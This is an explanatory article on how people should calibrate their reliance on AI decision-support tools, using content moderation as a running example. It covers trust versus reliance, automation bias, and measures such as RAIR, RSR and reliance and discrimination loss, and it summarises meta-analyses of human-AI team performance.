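# Calibrated reliance on AI decision support in human-AI teams

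## What does it mean to rely on an AI tool to the right degree?

AI decision support systems give advice, evidence or a score to a person who then makes the decision. Some radiologists read scans with a program that marks suspicious areas. Content moderators, who decide whether posts break an online platform's rules, often see a label or a probability next to the post. Both the tools and their users make mistakes, so in every case the user must also decide whether to follow the tool. Researchers call reliance calibrated, or appropriate, when a person follows the tool where it is the better guide and their own judgement where that is better.

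### One moderator, one post, one recommendation

A moderator opens a post that a user has reported. Her screen shows the text, the thread around it and the output of a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories), which is "remove: hate speech". She decides whether to press "remove" or "keep", whatever the classifier's output.

Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system. The advisor supplies information or a recommendation, which the judge may use or ignore in making the final decision. In the early experiments, both the judge and the advisor were people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, describes the version in which a human judge takes advice from an AI system.

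Suppose the moderator has formed a view of the post before she looks at the box. If she already meant to remove it, pressing "remove" doesn't show whether she relied on the tool, because she would have done the same without it. Her choice shows this only when her view and the tool's recommendation differ. When they do, exactly one of them is right, because there are only two buttons.

Suppose the post quotes a racist insult to condemn it. She understands this but removes the post because the box reads "remove". This is over-reliance, because she followed the tool when her own judgement was better. Now suppose the post contains a number that neo-Nazis use as a code. She doesn't know the code, so she thinks the post is harmless and keeps it even though the box reads "remove". This is under-reliance, because she rejected the tool's advice when it was better than her own judgement.

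Much of the literature uses looser definitions. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The looser and stricter definitions differ when the moderator and the tool make the same mistake. By the looser definition she has over-relied, even though she might have made the same mistake without the tool. Formal measures of reliance differ partly on this point.

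A harder problem is that the best policy for using a tool can still lead to over-reliance in individual cases. Suppose a tool is right on 90 posts in 100, and a moderator working alone is right on 80. If she has no way to tell which of the tool's answers are wrong, her best policy is to follow it every time. She will then make ten errors, some of them on posts she would have judged correctly alone, and those count as over-reliance when each case is assessed separately. Raees and Papangelis, however, argue that someone who accepts everything an accurate system recommends is merely complying, even if the results improve, because appropriate reliance requires telling good advice from bad and acting on the difference. They have a point, since a moderator who never checks the tool's answers will not notice if it breaks. But she can only tell good advice from bad if something in the post or on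 the screen helps her do so, so calibrated reliance depends on the information available to her as well as on her skill.

All of this also assumes that there is a right decision about the post. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) observes that research on over-reliance has mostly focused on fields with clear standards to check against, and that over-reliance is harder to detect without them. Moderation falls somewhere in between, because a platform has written rules but reviewers who know a community well may still disagree about whether a joke counts as an attack on it. In practice, the "right" decision is often the verdict of a panel or a senior reviewer, which reflects their blind spots.

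### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that shaped much of the later research, distinguishes trust from reliance, which people treat as the same thing in everyday speech. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. The review connects the two with a sequence borrowed from social psychology: beliefs about the tool shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention only as far as time, workload and other constraints allow.

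A person can therefore trust a tool a lot but rely on it little, or the reverse. For example, a moderator might think highly of her classifier and recommend it to colleagues. It marks a post as abusive because of a word that friends in her home city use as a greeting. She knows the word and keeps the post. She did not rely on the tool here, which is consistent with her high trust in it.

Her colleague thinks the classifier is poor and has told his team lead so. It is the last hour of his shift, he has 300 posts left and a target to meet, and wherever the box reads "remove" he presses "remove". He relies on the tool almost completely while trusting it very little. Ibrahim and colleagues list several influences on reliance besides trust, among them saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, likewise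 points to earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. (Lee and See describe time pressure working the other way: operators who trusted an automated controller and meant to use it, but had no time to engage it. A moderation tool puts its advice on the screen unasked, so going along with it is usually the quicker course.)

Ranking these two moderators by a trust questionnaire would give the opposite order from ranking them by their logged decisions. So if trust scores rise after a platform redesigns its tool, that isn't by itself evidence that anyone is making better decisions.

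Research has not always distinguished trust, which is a belief, from reliance, which is an action. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 papers for *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* and found that "calibrated trust", "appropriate reliance", "warranted trust" and several other terms were often used as synonyms. One of the papers' definitions of "appropriate trust" is the share of tasks on which participants used the model's prediction when it was correct and did not use it when it was wrong. This measures actions, and is in effect the accuracy of the final decisions. Mehrotra and colleagues prefer to define appropriate trust by belief. On their definition, trust is appropriate when a person believes the system to be as trustworthy as it actually is.

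### Habits and biases

Most moderators practice conditional reliance, which means they follow a tool in some kinds of case and not in others, depending on a cue. One may accept its labels for spam and nudity but ignore them for political satire, while another may follow it only when the score is above 95%. In practice, calibrated reliance mostly takes this form, provided the cue is a good one. A moderator who follows the tool whenever its explanation is long also relies on it conditionally, but this helps her only if long explanations tend to accompany correct labels.

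Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. It can lead to an error of commission, as when a moderator removes a post because the classifier labelled it "remove", although the thread shows that two friends are teasing each other. It can also lead to an error of omission, as when a moderator skims past a threatening post because the classifier didn't highlight it.

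Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from a machine that one would accept from a person. For example, a moderator might remove a post when a senior colleague notes that a phrase in it is local slang for a beating, but keep the post when an AI tool generates the same note. Experiments have also found that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, so neither tendency is universal.

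Automation bias is one possible cause of over-reliance, and algorithm aversion is one possible cause of under-reliance. A tired moderator at the end of his shift can over-rely on a tool without favouring machines. A colleague with a strong automation bias may do little harm for months if the tool is excellent, until it meets a new kind of case. Ibrahim and colleagues name other causes of under-reliance, such as an inflated view of one's own ability or the memory of a past error by the machine. A manager therefore cannot tell what to fix just from a high rate of over-reliance in a team's records.

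### Ideas from cockpits and control rooms

Most of this vocabulary comes from human factors, the study of people working with machines. Mehrotra and colleagues recount that computer-based decision aids spread in the early 1980s, and that early studies found users following the aids' advice even when it was clearly wrong. By the 1990s, researchers were asking how an operator's trust could match a machine's abilities.

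In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people relate to automation. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on human performance. A modern example would be a platform that halves the time allowed per post on the grounds that the AI has already looked at it. Such abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

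Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who ignored how rarely the event being detected occurs. In content moderation, suppose 10 posts in 1,000 break a rule, and a classifier flags 90% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. It raises 9 correct flags and 99 false ones. A moderator who finds that eleven out of twelve flags are wrong will soon stop reading them, and will then miss the 9 posts that were flagged correctly.

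Lee and See adopted the terms misuse and disuse and illustrated them with accidents and factory studies. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See used three properties to describe how well trust fits a machine.

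Calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's capability. Too much trust, called overtrust, can lead to misuse, and too little, called distrust, can lead to disuse.

Resolution is how much trust changes as the tool's capability changes. If a platform replaces its classifier and the error rate falls from 30% to 5%, but the moderators' trust in the tool barely changes, their trust has poor resolution.

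Specificity is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between a tool's functions and between moments in time. A moderator whose trust has high functional specificity trusts the spam detector and the hate-speech detector each on its own record, while one whose trust has low functional specificity has a single opinion of "the AI". Trust with high temporal specificity changes as the tool's reliability changes. For example, new slogans appear within days of a disputed election, and a classifier trained before the vote has no examples of them. A moderator whose trust has high temporal specificity is more careful with those posts until the classifier has been trained on the new slogans.

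*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) applies these three terms, which were developed for older machines, to coding assistants. Lee and See wrote mainly about operators who engage or disengage an automatic system, and they admitted that treating this as a yes-or-no choice was a simplification. But a moderator decides whether to rely on the tool for each post, which makes specificity more important.

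### One tool, two languages

Specificity matters most when a tool works in one language and fails in another. In an invented example, a queue holds 800 posts in English and 200 in Amharic. The tool is right on 95% of the English posts and 60% of the Amharic ones. The moderator is fluent in both languages and, working alone, is right on 85% of the posts in each.

| What the moderator does | English posts judged correctly (of 800) | Amharic posts judged correctly (of 200) | Total (of 1,000) |
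|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 680 | 170 | 850 |
| Always follows it | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| Follows it in English only | 760 | 170 | 930 |

The tool is right 88% of the time over the whole queue, and the moderator is right 85% of the time. If she knew the tool's overall accuracy, her trust in the tool as a whole would be well calibrated, and she might reasonably follow it on every post. Her overall accuracy would improve, but her errors on Amharic posts would rise from 30 to 80, and a manager who tracked only the total would count the change as a success. The solution is to trust the tool in the other language but not in Amharic, which a uniform increase or decrease in trust cannot achieve.

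A model's accuracy can vary between languages in ways that a user cannot easily guess. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave the same exam-style questions to three language models in five languages. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 59% correctly in English and 23% in German, which is no better than guessing among four options. It did better in Japanese (31%) and Mandarin (42%), although its developer lists German as a supported language and not the other two, so the official list was a poor guide to accuracy. The gap was much narrower for GPT-4o, the strongest of the three, with 81% in English and between 76% and 78% in the other languages. These models date from 2024 and the questions were not moderation cases, so the results don't show how large the gaps are in current tools.

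People may also carry expectations from one kind of work to the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) hypothesizes that a person's first estimate of an AI system's accuracy on a new task stays anchored to their conclusion from the previous task. If this also holds between languages, a moderator who moves from the English queue to the Amharic one will start out trusting the tool too much.

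### Two meanings of "calibration"

In machine learning, "calibrated" describes the model rather than the user. A model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, is well calibrated if answers given at 70% are right about 70% of the time. Calibrated reliance describes how a person uses those answers. Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. A moderator may ignore well-calibrated scores, or she may have learned from experience that "90%" on a poorly calibrated tool means something like 60% and act accordingly.

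Rathi and colleagues tested both AI models and people. They prompted each model to attach a phrase such as "I think" or "it's definitely" to its answers, and counted how often a strongly worded answer was wrong. For GPT-4o, the rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. They also recruited bilingual speakers, showed them hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up.

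GPT-4o hedged far more often in Japanese than in English, in line with the norms of the language. But bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English counterpart. Rathi and colleagues estimate that these two effects roughly cancel out, so the extra hedging would do little to make Japanese users safer.

Even with a perfectly calibrated score, the moderator has to compare the tool's chance of being right with her own. A recommendation at 70% is worth following if she would be right less than 70% of the time on similar posts. That is probably true of a new recruit reading slang she has never heard, but someone who grew up with that slang should usually go with her own reading.

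## How is over-reliance or under-reliance measured?

Most researchers measure over-reliance and under-reliance by asking people to make each decision twice, once without the AI's advice and once with it. A log of finished decisions isn't enough, because it doesn't record what the person would have decided without the advice.

### Deciding before and after the advice

The participant studies a case alone and commits to an answer, then sees the AI's advice and either keeps or changes that answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took this protocol from experiments with human advisors and used it to build a measure of reliance. With two possible answers, a disagreement between the participant's first answer and the AI's can end in four ways.

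| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the AI's answer | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the AI's answer | Incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) |

Schemmer and colleagues summarize these outcomes with two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often the person accepted the AI's correction when the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often the person kept their initial answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

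RAIR = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)

RSR = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person who scores 1 on both has taken all the good advice and rejected all the bad advice.

### Two hundred disagreements

Suppose a moderator works through 1,000 posts in this way, choosing "keep" or "remove" before and after she sees the AI's label. Her first decision matches the label on 800 posts and differs on 200. Of those 200, 140 are in standard English and 60 are in a dialect that the AI handles badly. A panel of senior reviewers, some of whom speak the dialect, judges which decision was right.

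| Posts with disagreement | AI right | Moderator's first decision right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| Dialect | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| All | 120 | 80 | 200 |

After seeing the labels, she follows the AI on 100 of the 120 posts where it is right and on 50 of the 80 where it is wrong.

RAIR = 100 ÷ (100 + 20) ≈ 0.83

RSR = 30 ÷ (30 + 50) = 0.375

She accepts most of the corrections she needs, but she also abandons five out of every eight correct judgements that the AI contradicts. Her RAIR alone would look excellent, but so would that of a moderator who always follows the AI, whose RAIR is 1 and whose RSR is 0.

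Someone who can't tell good advice from bad and switches at random on three posts in four would have a RAIR of about 0.75 and an RSR of about 0.25. The two rates add up to about 1 however often such a person switches, because switching more often raises the RAIR and lowers the RSR by about the same amount. The moderator's rates add up to 1.21, so she has some ability to pick out the good advice.

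The same calculation can be applied to Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, which asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a text classifier. In the group that saw only the advice, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. These people therefore switched on 30% of the correct advice they needed and on 28% of the wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues read the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but a simpler reading is that they seldom changed their minds. In a group that also saw which words had influenced the classifier, RAIR was 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and RSR was 69%, not reliably different from the first group's. This second group seems to have distinguished a little between good and bad advice.

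In other experiments, the two rates have moved in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a higher RAIR when explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the case. People who saw examples also had a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. A single score for "appropriate reliance" could have hidden both changes.

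Some cruder measures can be computed without knowing the right answers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports RAIR and RSR alongside an agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the AI's, and a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. The moderator's agreement fraction is 95%, if she never departs from a label she already agreed with, and her switch fraction is 75%. A platform can compute the agreement fraction from ordinary logs (it is 100% minus the override rate that managers watch), but neither fraction measures whether a moderator switches on the right posts.

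### When the same team seems to rely too much and too little

A colleague of the moderator goes through the same 200 disagreements, with the same first decisions. He follows the AI on 85 of the 120 posts where it is right and on 55 of the 80 where it is wrong. He ends with 85 + 25 = 110 correct decisions, which is more than the 80 he had before the advice but fewer than the 120 he would have had by always following the AI.

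Of his 90 errors, 55 came from accepting bad advice and 35 from refusing good advice. By that count his main problem is over-reliance, and he needs to become more sceptical. His manager might still conclude that he under-relies, since following the advice more often would have raised his score.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out a contradiction that recurs in the research. Many teams do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests under-reliance, yet researchers who sort the errors find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance. Guo and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, "follow the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong", because it combines two separate tasks: knowing how often the AI is right,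 and judging from the case at hand whether it is right this time.

Their alternative starts with the reliance level. This is the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from the person's own first answer:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ first answer)

With two labels, the reliance level equals the switch fraction. Guo and colleagues judge whether a level is too high or too low by comparing it with that of an ideal decision-maker. This imaginary person sees the same information, knows how often the human and the AI are each right given that information, and picks the answer with the higher expected score. People over-rely if their reliance level is above the ideal one and under-rely if it is below.

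Suppose the only useful cue in the 200 posts is their language. The AI is right on 110 of the 140 standard-English posts (79%), so the ideal decision-maker follows it on all of them. It is right on only 10 of the 60 dialect posts (17%), so they follow it on none of those. The ideal reliance level is therefore 140 ÷ 200 = 0.70.

The colleague followed the AI on 85 + 55 = 140 posts, so his reliance level is also 0.70. He neither over-relies nor under-relies in Guo and colleagues' sense, because he follows the AI exactly as often as he should. But he chooses poorly which posts to follow it on. He made 110 correct decisions, and he could have expected 108 if he had picked the 140 posts at random. Urging him to trust the tool more, or less, would not help him choose better.

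### How much of the loss comes from following the wrong posts?

The original moderator followed the AI on 150 posts, which gives her a reliance level of 0.75, slightly above the ideal. By Guo and colleagues' definition she over-relies. How much this matters depends on what it costs her, and their framework measures the cost in correct decisions. (It can use any other scoring rule, for example one that penalises a missed threat more heavily than a wrongly removed joke.)

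The floor, called the rational baseline, is the score of the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer. Here these give 120 and 80 correct decisions, so the baseline is 120. The ceiling, called the rational benchmark, is the score of an ideal decision-maker, who follows the AI only on posts in standard English and keeps their own answer on the rest. That gives 110 + 50 = 160 correct decisions. The 40-post difference is the most anyone can gain by combining the AI's answers with their own when language is the only cue.

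The moderator got 100 + 30 = 130 posts right. She captured 10 of the 40 available posts. To find out why she missed the other 30, Guo and colleagues also calculate the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as she did, but may choose on which posts.

A decision-maker who follows the AI on 150 posts does best to include all 140 posts in standard English, where the AI is right on 110. The other 10 must be dialect posts. Language is the only cue, so the decision-maker can't distinguish one dialect post from another, and the AI will be right on about one in six of these 10, or 1.7 posts. On the remaining 50 dialect posts, the decision-maker keeps the human answer, which is right on five in six, or 41.7 posts.

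110 + 1.7 + 41.7 ≈ 153.3

| Policy | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Always keep the first decision | 80 |
| Always follow the AI (rational baseline) | 120 |
| What the moderator did | 130 |
| Best use of her reliance level of 0.75 | 153.3 |
| Follow the AI on standard English only (rational benchmark) | 160 |

Following the AI too often accounts for the drop from 160 to 153.3, and following it on the wrong posts accounts for the further drop to 130. Dividing each drop by the 40 posts at stake gives the two losses.

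Reliance loss = (160 − 153.3) ÷ 40 ≈ 0.17

Discrimination loss = (153.3 − 130) ÷ 40 ≈ 0.58

Discrimination loss is more than three times as large. Correcting her reliance level without improving her choice of posts would make her decisions less accurate. If she followed the AI on ten fewer posts, picked at random from the 150, she would on average lose 6.7 correct decisions and gain 3.3. She needs a better sense of which labels to doubt, and the totals suggest looking at dialect posts. The AI was wrong on only 30 of the standard-English posts, so at least 20 of the 50 wrong labels she accepted were on dialect posts.

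For her colleague, the reliance loss is 0 and the discrimination loss is (160 − 110) ÷ 40 = 1.25. The discrimination loss exceeds 1 because he ended up below the baseline.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to data from three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had asked people to answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this accounted for very little of the loss in performance, nearly all of which came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people who learned the AI's accuracy and people who saw a heatmap of important words had similar reliance losses. Those who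 knew the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss, which helps explain why they made better decisions.

Even when reliance appears to improve, it is worth checking whether people are simply following the AI more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI didn't differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. People may just have followed it more, which raises appropriate reliance whenever most of the advice is correct.

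### The benchmark depends on the cues

The figures of 0.17 and 0.58 depend on the assumption that language is the only cue. If an analyst instead treats every post as unique, with its own wording and thread, and lets the ideal decision-maker know who was right on each one, the benchmark rises to 200, because either the moderator or the AI was right on every disputed post. The ideal reliance level falls to 0.60. With 150 follows, the moderator could then make at most 170 correct decisions, and both losses are divided by the 80 posts between baseline and benchmark. Although the moderator's behaviour has not changed, her reliance loss more than doubles to (200 − 170) ÷ 80 ≈ 0.38, and her discrimination loss falls to (170 − 130) ÷ 80 = 0.50.

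Guo and colleagues treat the performance of an ideal, all-knowing decision-maker as an upper bound, because some of the patterns it uses may be accidents of the sample. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and check that patterns in one part of the data also hold in another. Their main reanalyses use the upper bound, and they report that the coarser grouping supports the same conclusions.

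An analyst can also set the benchmark too low by giving the ideal decision-maker too few cues. If the analyst leaves out language, the ideal decision-maker can do no better than follow the AI on every case and get 120 right. The moderator got 130, so unless she was lucky, she was using something the analyst had left out, perhaps the language or a sense of when her own first decision was a guess.

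### Three views in the literature

Researchers have not agreed on one way to measure over-reliance and under-reliance. The 22 experimental papers in Raees and Papangelis's review all use objective measures, which record what people did rather than what they said about the tool. Ten take what the review describes as the traditional view, which considers only the AI's advice and the final decision. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, who use relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

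The remaining two use a "dominance" view, in which reliance is judged by whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm. This view covers all eight combinations of right or wrong first answer, advice and final answer, including those in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Its vocabulary can be confusing because accepting correct advice after a wrong first answer is called "beneficial over-reliance", whereas Schemmer and colleagues count this as correct AI reliance.

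The choice of view can change the result a great deal. Suppose that in the 1,000-post queue, the moderator and the AI agreed on 800 posts, where they were both right on 740 and both wrong on 60, and that she kept the shared answer each time. The traditional view counts all the wrong AI labels she accepted, 50 + 60 = 110 out of 140, for an over-reliance rate of 79%. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the shared mistakes, so the rate is 50 out of 80, or 63%. Raees and Papangelis list another formula, which divides the 50 by all 200 initial disagreements and gives 25%. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates from different papers has to check the denominators first.

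Of the 22 studies, 20 tested novices, mostly crowd workers, and about a third simulated the AI instead of building one. Raees and Papangelis also note that most studies measured isolated interactions, although a person's reliance may change with use. So even sound formulas have mostly been applied to people new to both the task and the tool. A platform could compute RAIR and RSR for a professional moderator, who has seen thousands of labels and has habits about them, but published values give little idea of what to expect.

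### What agreement hides

RAIR, RSR and the reliance level don't cover the 800 posts where the moderator and the AI agreed. Reliance can't be seen in such cases, and Schemmer and colleagues leave them out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), a study of disease screening, does the same.

The exclusion is logical, but it leaves out some of the most worrying posts, including 60 on which the moderator and the AI made the same mistake. If the AI had disagreed with her, she might have reread the thread or asked a colleague, but the two-step protocol can't detect whether the AI's agreement kept her from checking again. A platform whose moderators tend to make the same mistakes as the AI could have few disagreements and good RAIR and RSR values while wrongly removing many posts.

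The two-step protocol also changes the work it measures. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object that many real decisions involve no separate first answer, and that people who have committed to one may cling to it. One of Guo and colleagues' reanalyses supports the concern. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's came closer to the ideal reliance level than people who saw both at once, though they were slightly worse at telling when to follow the AI. Two-step experiments may therefore overstate how well moderators rely on AI when their screens show the label from the start.

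The answer a person gives before seeing the AI's advice may not stay independent of the AI. Von Felten and colleagues noted that repeated contact with the AI could influence people's first answers on later cases. If a moderator gradually picks up her classifier's patterns, her first decisions will agree with it more often, and measures that count how often she switches to its advice will miss her growing over-reliance.

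Schoeffer and colleagues' method doesn't require the person's first answer. It uses three figures from an ordinary log: how often the AI was right, how often the person followed it, and how often the final decision was right. For the moderator's whole queue, these are 86%, 95% and 87%. Because there are only two possible labels, we can calculate from these figures that she followed correct labels on 84% of posts and wrong ones on 11%, and overrode correct labels on 2% and wrong ones on 3%.

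This method shows differences in reliance that accuracy alone does not. In one of Schoeffer and colleagues' examples, an AI is right 70% of the time, and people who follow its advice at random half the time are right in 50% of cases. One change to the tool leads people to follow the advice 30% of the time, and another leads them to follow it 90% of the time. Both changes raise accuracy to 60%. After the first change, people follow only correct advice. After the second, all the advice they override is correct.

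But without first answers, the method can't distinguish a moderator who made a mistake because of the AI from one who would have made it anyway. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest calling it over-reliance when people follow the AI more often than it is right. The moderator follows it on 95% of posts and it is right on 86%, so she over-relies. But the best policy the available cue allows is to follow the AI on everything except disputed dialect posts. That would mean following it on 94% of posts, which also counts as over-reliance by this standard.

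### Judging with hindsight

RAIR and RSR have a similar weakness because they score each decision by its outcome. If the moderator followed the ideal policy for the 200 disputed posts, her RAIR would be 110 ÷ 120 ≈ 0.92 and her RSR 50 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.63. Thirty decisions would still count as over-reliance and 10 as under-reliance, although she could not have chosen better with language as her only cue. Schemmer and colleagues accept that perfect scores are unattainable in practice, since some AI errors follow no pattern a person could spot.

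Guo and colleagues credit Fok and Weld with the distinction between outcome-graded reliance, which judges each decision by whether the advice proved correct, and strategy-graded reliance, which judges it by what the person could reasonably have expected. Guo and colleagues' own framework is strategy-graded. It also treats some mistakes as worse than others. If the AI and the moderator are each right about half the time on some kind of post, it hardly matters whether she follows the AI or her own judgment, so the framework assigns almost no loss to either choice.

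Strategy grading needs more data, though, because the analyst has to estimate how often the moderator and the AI are each right on each kind of post. For last week's slang, there may be only a handful of examples. Outcome grading works on any post with a known answer. It may also be more useful to a moderator reviewing a mistake, as long as her manager doesn't treat every bad outcome as bad judgement.

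Both approaches are harder to apply when there are more than two labels. In von Felten and colleagues' study, participants chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever. If a person chooses a cold, the AI predicts influenza and the patient has dengue, the person and the AI disagree and are both wrong. The same difficulty arises in content moderation when moderators can also add a warning label or limit a post's reach. Guo and colleagues' framework currently allows only a choice between the person's first answer and the AI's.

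### When reviewers dispute the right answer

Every figure so far, except the agreement and switch fractions, depends on the panel's verdicts. In the hotel-review experiments, the correct answers were known because crowd workers had written the fake reviews on request. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers have mostly tested their measures on tasks like this one, which have a fixed right answer. Moderation often has no fixed right answer, and this can badly distort the measures.

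Suppose a different panel, with no dialect speakers on it, reviews the 60 disputed dialect posts. On 25 of the 50 where the original panel sided with the moderator, the new one sides with the AI. The AI now counts as right on 35 of the 60 dialect posts, so the ideal decision-maker follows it there too, and the ideal reliance level rises from 0.70 to 1. The moderator's own level is still 0.75, so she has gone from slightly over-relying to badly under-relying, although her decisions are the same. Her two losses can no longer be calculated, because always following the AI is now both the baseline and the benchmark, which makes the formulas divide by zero.

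Random mistakes by the panel would not bias the results in any particular direction, but a panel that doesn't know the dialect will tend to make the same mistakes as an AI that doesn't know it. Moderators then score better when they accept the AI's errors, and those who understand the posts score worse. Publishing the figures under both panels' verdicts would at least expose the problem.

It may also help to know where disputes are likely. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) studied moderation as a task with no single correct answer. He showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. They took about 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur and they had to weigh other things, such as the topic and the replies. Six AI models that reason in writing before they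 answer also wrote longer reasoning for these pairs. A platform can record time and reasoning length without knowing the right answer, and could use them to choose which posts need a larger panel. These measurements don't show who was right, and Davidson did not measure reliance.

Instead of forcing the panel to a single verdict, an analyst could score each decision by the share of reviewers who support it, since Guo and colleagues' framework accepts any scoring rule. If three reviewers out of five would keep a post, "keep" scores 0.6 and "remove" scores 0.4, so a moderator who follows the AI and removes the post loses 0.2 of a point instead of a whole one. Contested posts would then affect the results less than clear ones. The scores would still depend on who sits on the panel. If one reviewer in five speaks the dialect and the other four misread a greeting as a threat, a moderator who correctly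 keeps the post scores only 0.2.

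## Do people with AI advice decide better than either alone?

People who get advice from an AI tool usually decide better than people who get none. But when the tool is more accurate than the person, people with its advice usually do worse than the tool alone. A person and an AI together sometimes beat either one alone, which is called complementary performance, but in the average experiment on decisions they do not.

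### What the pooled experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the systems were predictive tools rather than generative AI, so the figures mainly describe an earlier generation of AI.

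Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g so they could compare different kinds of score. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

Doing better than people alone is the much easier test to pass. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that many studies found an improvement mainly because the AI was more accurate than the people, who could have done as well by accepting every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues regard the easier test as the right one where law or ethics rules out full automation. They add that a person may be worth keeping to guard against rare, very serious mistakes that barely affect an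 accuracy score.

Two features of the experiments made a large difference to the harder comparison.

| Results included | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not reliably different from zero) |
| AI better alone | −0.54 |
| People better alone | +0.46 |

About 85% of the results came from tasks that, like content moderation, involve choosing among fixed options. On average, showing an explanation or the tool's confidence made no reliable difference.

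Experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, described in the meta-analysis, show how much relative skill can matter. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same across tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Sticking to their own answers can't explain the improvement on birds, because it would have left people at 81%.

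Results also vary a lot around the average. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall gain or loss from combining people and AI, compared with the better of the two alone.

A newer synthesis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and they will repeat the process as new papers appear. The October 2026 run includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone and 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone, much the same pattern as before. However, the 0.35 gap rests on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The agents may also have made mistakes. Vaccaro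 and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the final decisions on which papers to include.

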